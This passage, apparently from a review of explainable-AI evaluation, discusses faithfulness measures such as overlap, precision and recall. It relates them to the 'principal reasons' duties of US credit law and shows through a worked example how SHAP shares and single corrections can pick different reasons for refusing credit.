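How overlap ranks the three explanations depends on the reference set. If the set is every input the model uses, which here is all four, the explanations tie, each with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. If it is the two inputs with the largest individual effects, feature agreement is 1, 0.5 and 0, which ranks the explanations in the same order as infidelity does.

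Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure by three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They rewrite eight measures in this form. All eight require an explanation to make a true claim about the model's outputs, but each requires a different claim. On this view, no experiment can show which measure is right in general, and users have to justify one for their purpose.

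The argument is convincing for those eight, but the scheme allows only tests that compare outputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention another possible view, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Someone with that view would disagree with them about what faithfulness is, and choosing a purpose would not resolve the disagreement.

### Does an overlap score fit the scheme?

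*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists precision and recall against a transparent model's known inputs as measures of fidelity. But an overlap score may not meet the conditions of Shanklin and colleagues' scheme. The measure must select its altered cases without querying the model further. Its judgement must depend on the model's scores for the original or the altered case, and on nothing else about the model. It must combine judgements using only their distribution, and the explanation must affect the result.

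Overlap with a fixed reference set R fails the condition on judgements. Recall is |N ∩ R| / |R|, which doesn't depend on the model's outputs once R is written down. If a lender replaced its model but the auditor kept the old R, every explanation's recall would stay the same.

A trick satisfies the wording of the conditions. An evaluator picks a random input from R and compares the applicant with a fixed baseline applicant who has a different score. If the explanation names the chosen input, the evaluator awards it the size of the difference between the two scores. The average award is recall multiplied by that difference. The difference is the same for every explanation, and the scheme allows such rescaling, but the model's outputs then have no influence on which explanation ranks higher. Shanklin and colleagues also want each judgement to be the quantity that the original measure computes,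 which excludes the trick.

Overlap is a test that alters the input if the reference set R comes from altering inputs. Suppose R contains every input whose replacement by a baseline value changes the score. If we replace a random input from the named set N and award 1 if the score changes and 0 if it doesn't, the average is |N ∩ R| / |N|, which is precision. Overlap then also needs a choice of baseline.

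The path a decision tree takes cannot be worked out from its outputs alone. Overlap with the path can therefore show whether an explanation names an input that the tree tested but that did not affect the output, which none of the eight measures can show.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law already requires something like precision and recall from explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons". Regulation B implements the Act. Its official interpretation, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires that the reasons given for credit scoring systems "relate only to those factors actually scored". It adds that "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded".

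The first demand is for a precision of 1, meaning that every reason given must be a factor the lender scored. If a lender's model uses income but not home ownership, telling a rejected tenant that the reason was not owning a home would fail this demand, even if home ownership predicted every decision. The second demand is for a recall of 1, meaning that the notice must include every principal reason, and these may be a small part of the scored factors. A notice that listed every scored factor would meet both demands without telling the applicant which reasons were the principal ones.

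These duties still apply after recent changes in the law. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular in 2022 stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. The Bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation of Regulation B remain in force. A final rule published in April 2026 removed Regulation B's effects test, under which a practice could be unlawful because of its disproportionate effect on a protected group. The rule kept the duty to notify and the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. It is therefore still important to know whether a model uses such a characteristic itself.

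The official interpretation gives two example methods for finding the principal reasons but doesn't require any particular one. Both pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. If applicants who just pass average 25 and 30, the gaps are 15 and 10, and income comes first. If all applicants average 22 and 38, the gaps are 12 and 18, and payment history comes first. These gaps are contributions measured from different averages, so a notice that gives one reason could have a recall of 1 under one method and 0 under the other.

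Shanklin and colleagues favor comparing the applicant with others close to the passing score, because the notice should explain why this person was refused rather than approved. They examine a procedure in which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo use a version of SHAP to take the difference between the scores of the applicant and an approved profile and divide it among the inputs. The procedure allows a profile near the passing score, but the researchers' illustration uses a much more favorable one.

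Even with an agreed comparison, "principal" is undefined when inputs interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under SHAP | Fall in log odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
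| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries if it followed the SHAP shares, but credit history and use of credit if it followed the effects of single corrections. Both notices name only factors the model scored, yet they share none. Neither pair scores highest on comprehensiveness, calculated on the log odds. Correcting late payments and inquiries lowers the log odds by 5.5, and correcting credit history and use of credit lowers them by 4. Correcting late payments and either one of the two interacting factors, credit history or use of credit, lowers them by 7.

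Shanklin and colleagues note that the notice is also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their record. If the lender had the wrong figure for use of credit, the notice based on SHAP shares would give the applicant no reason to check it. This favors single corrections, but they can fail too. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing. A reference set based on single corrections would leave out both factors, and a notice that mentioned neither could have perfect recall even if the penalty was the reason for the refusal.
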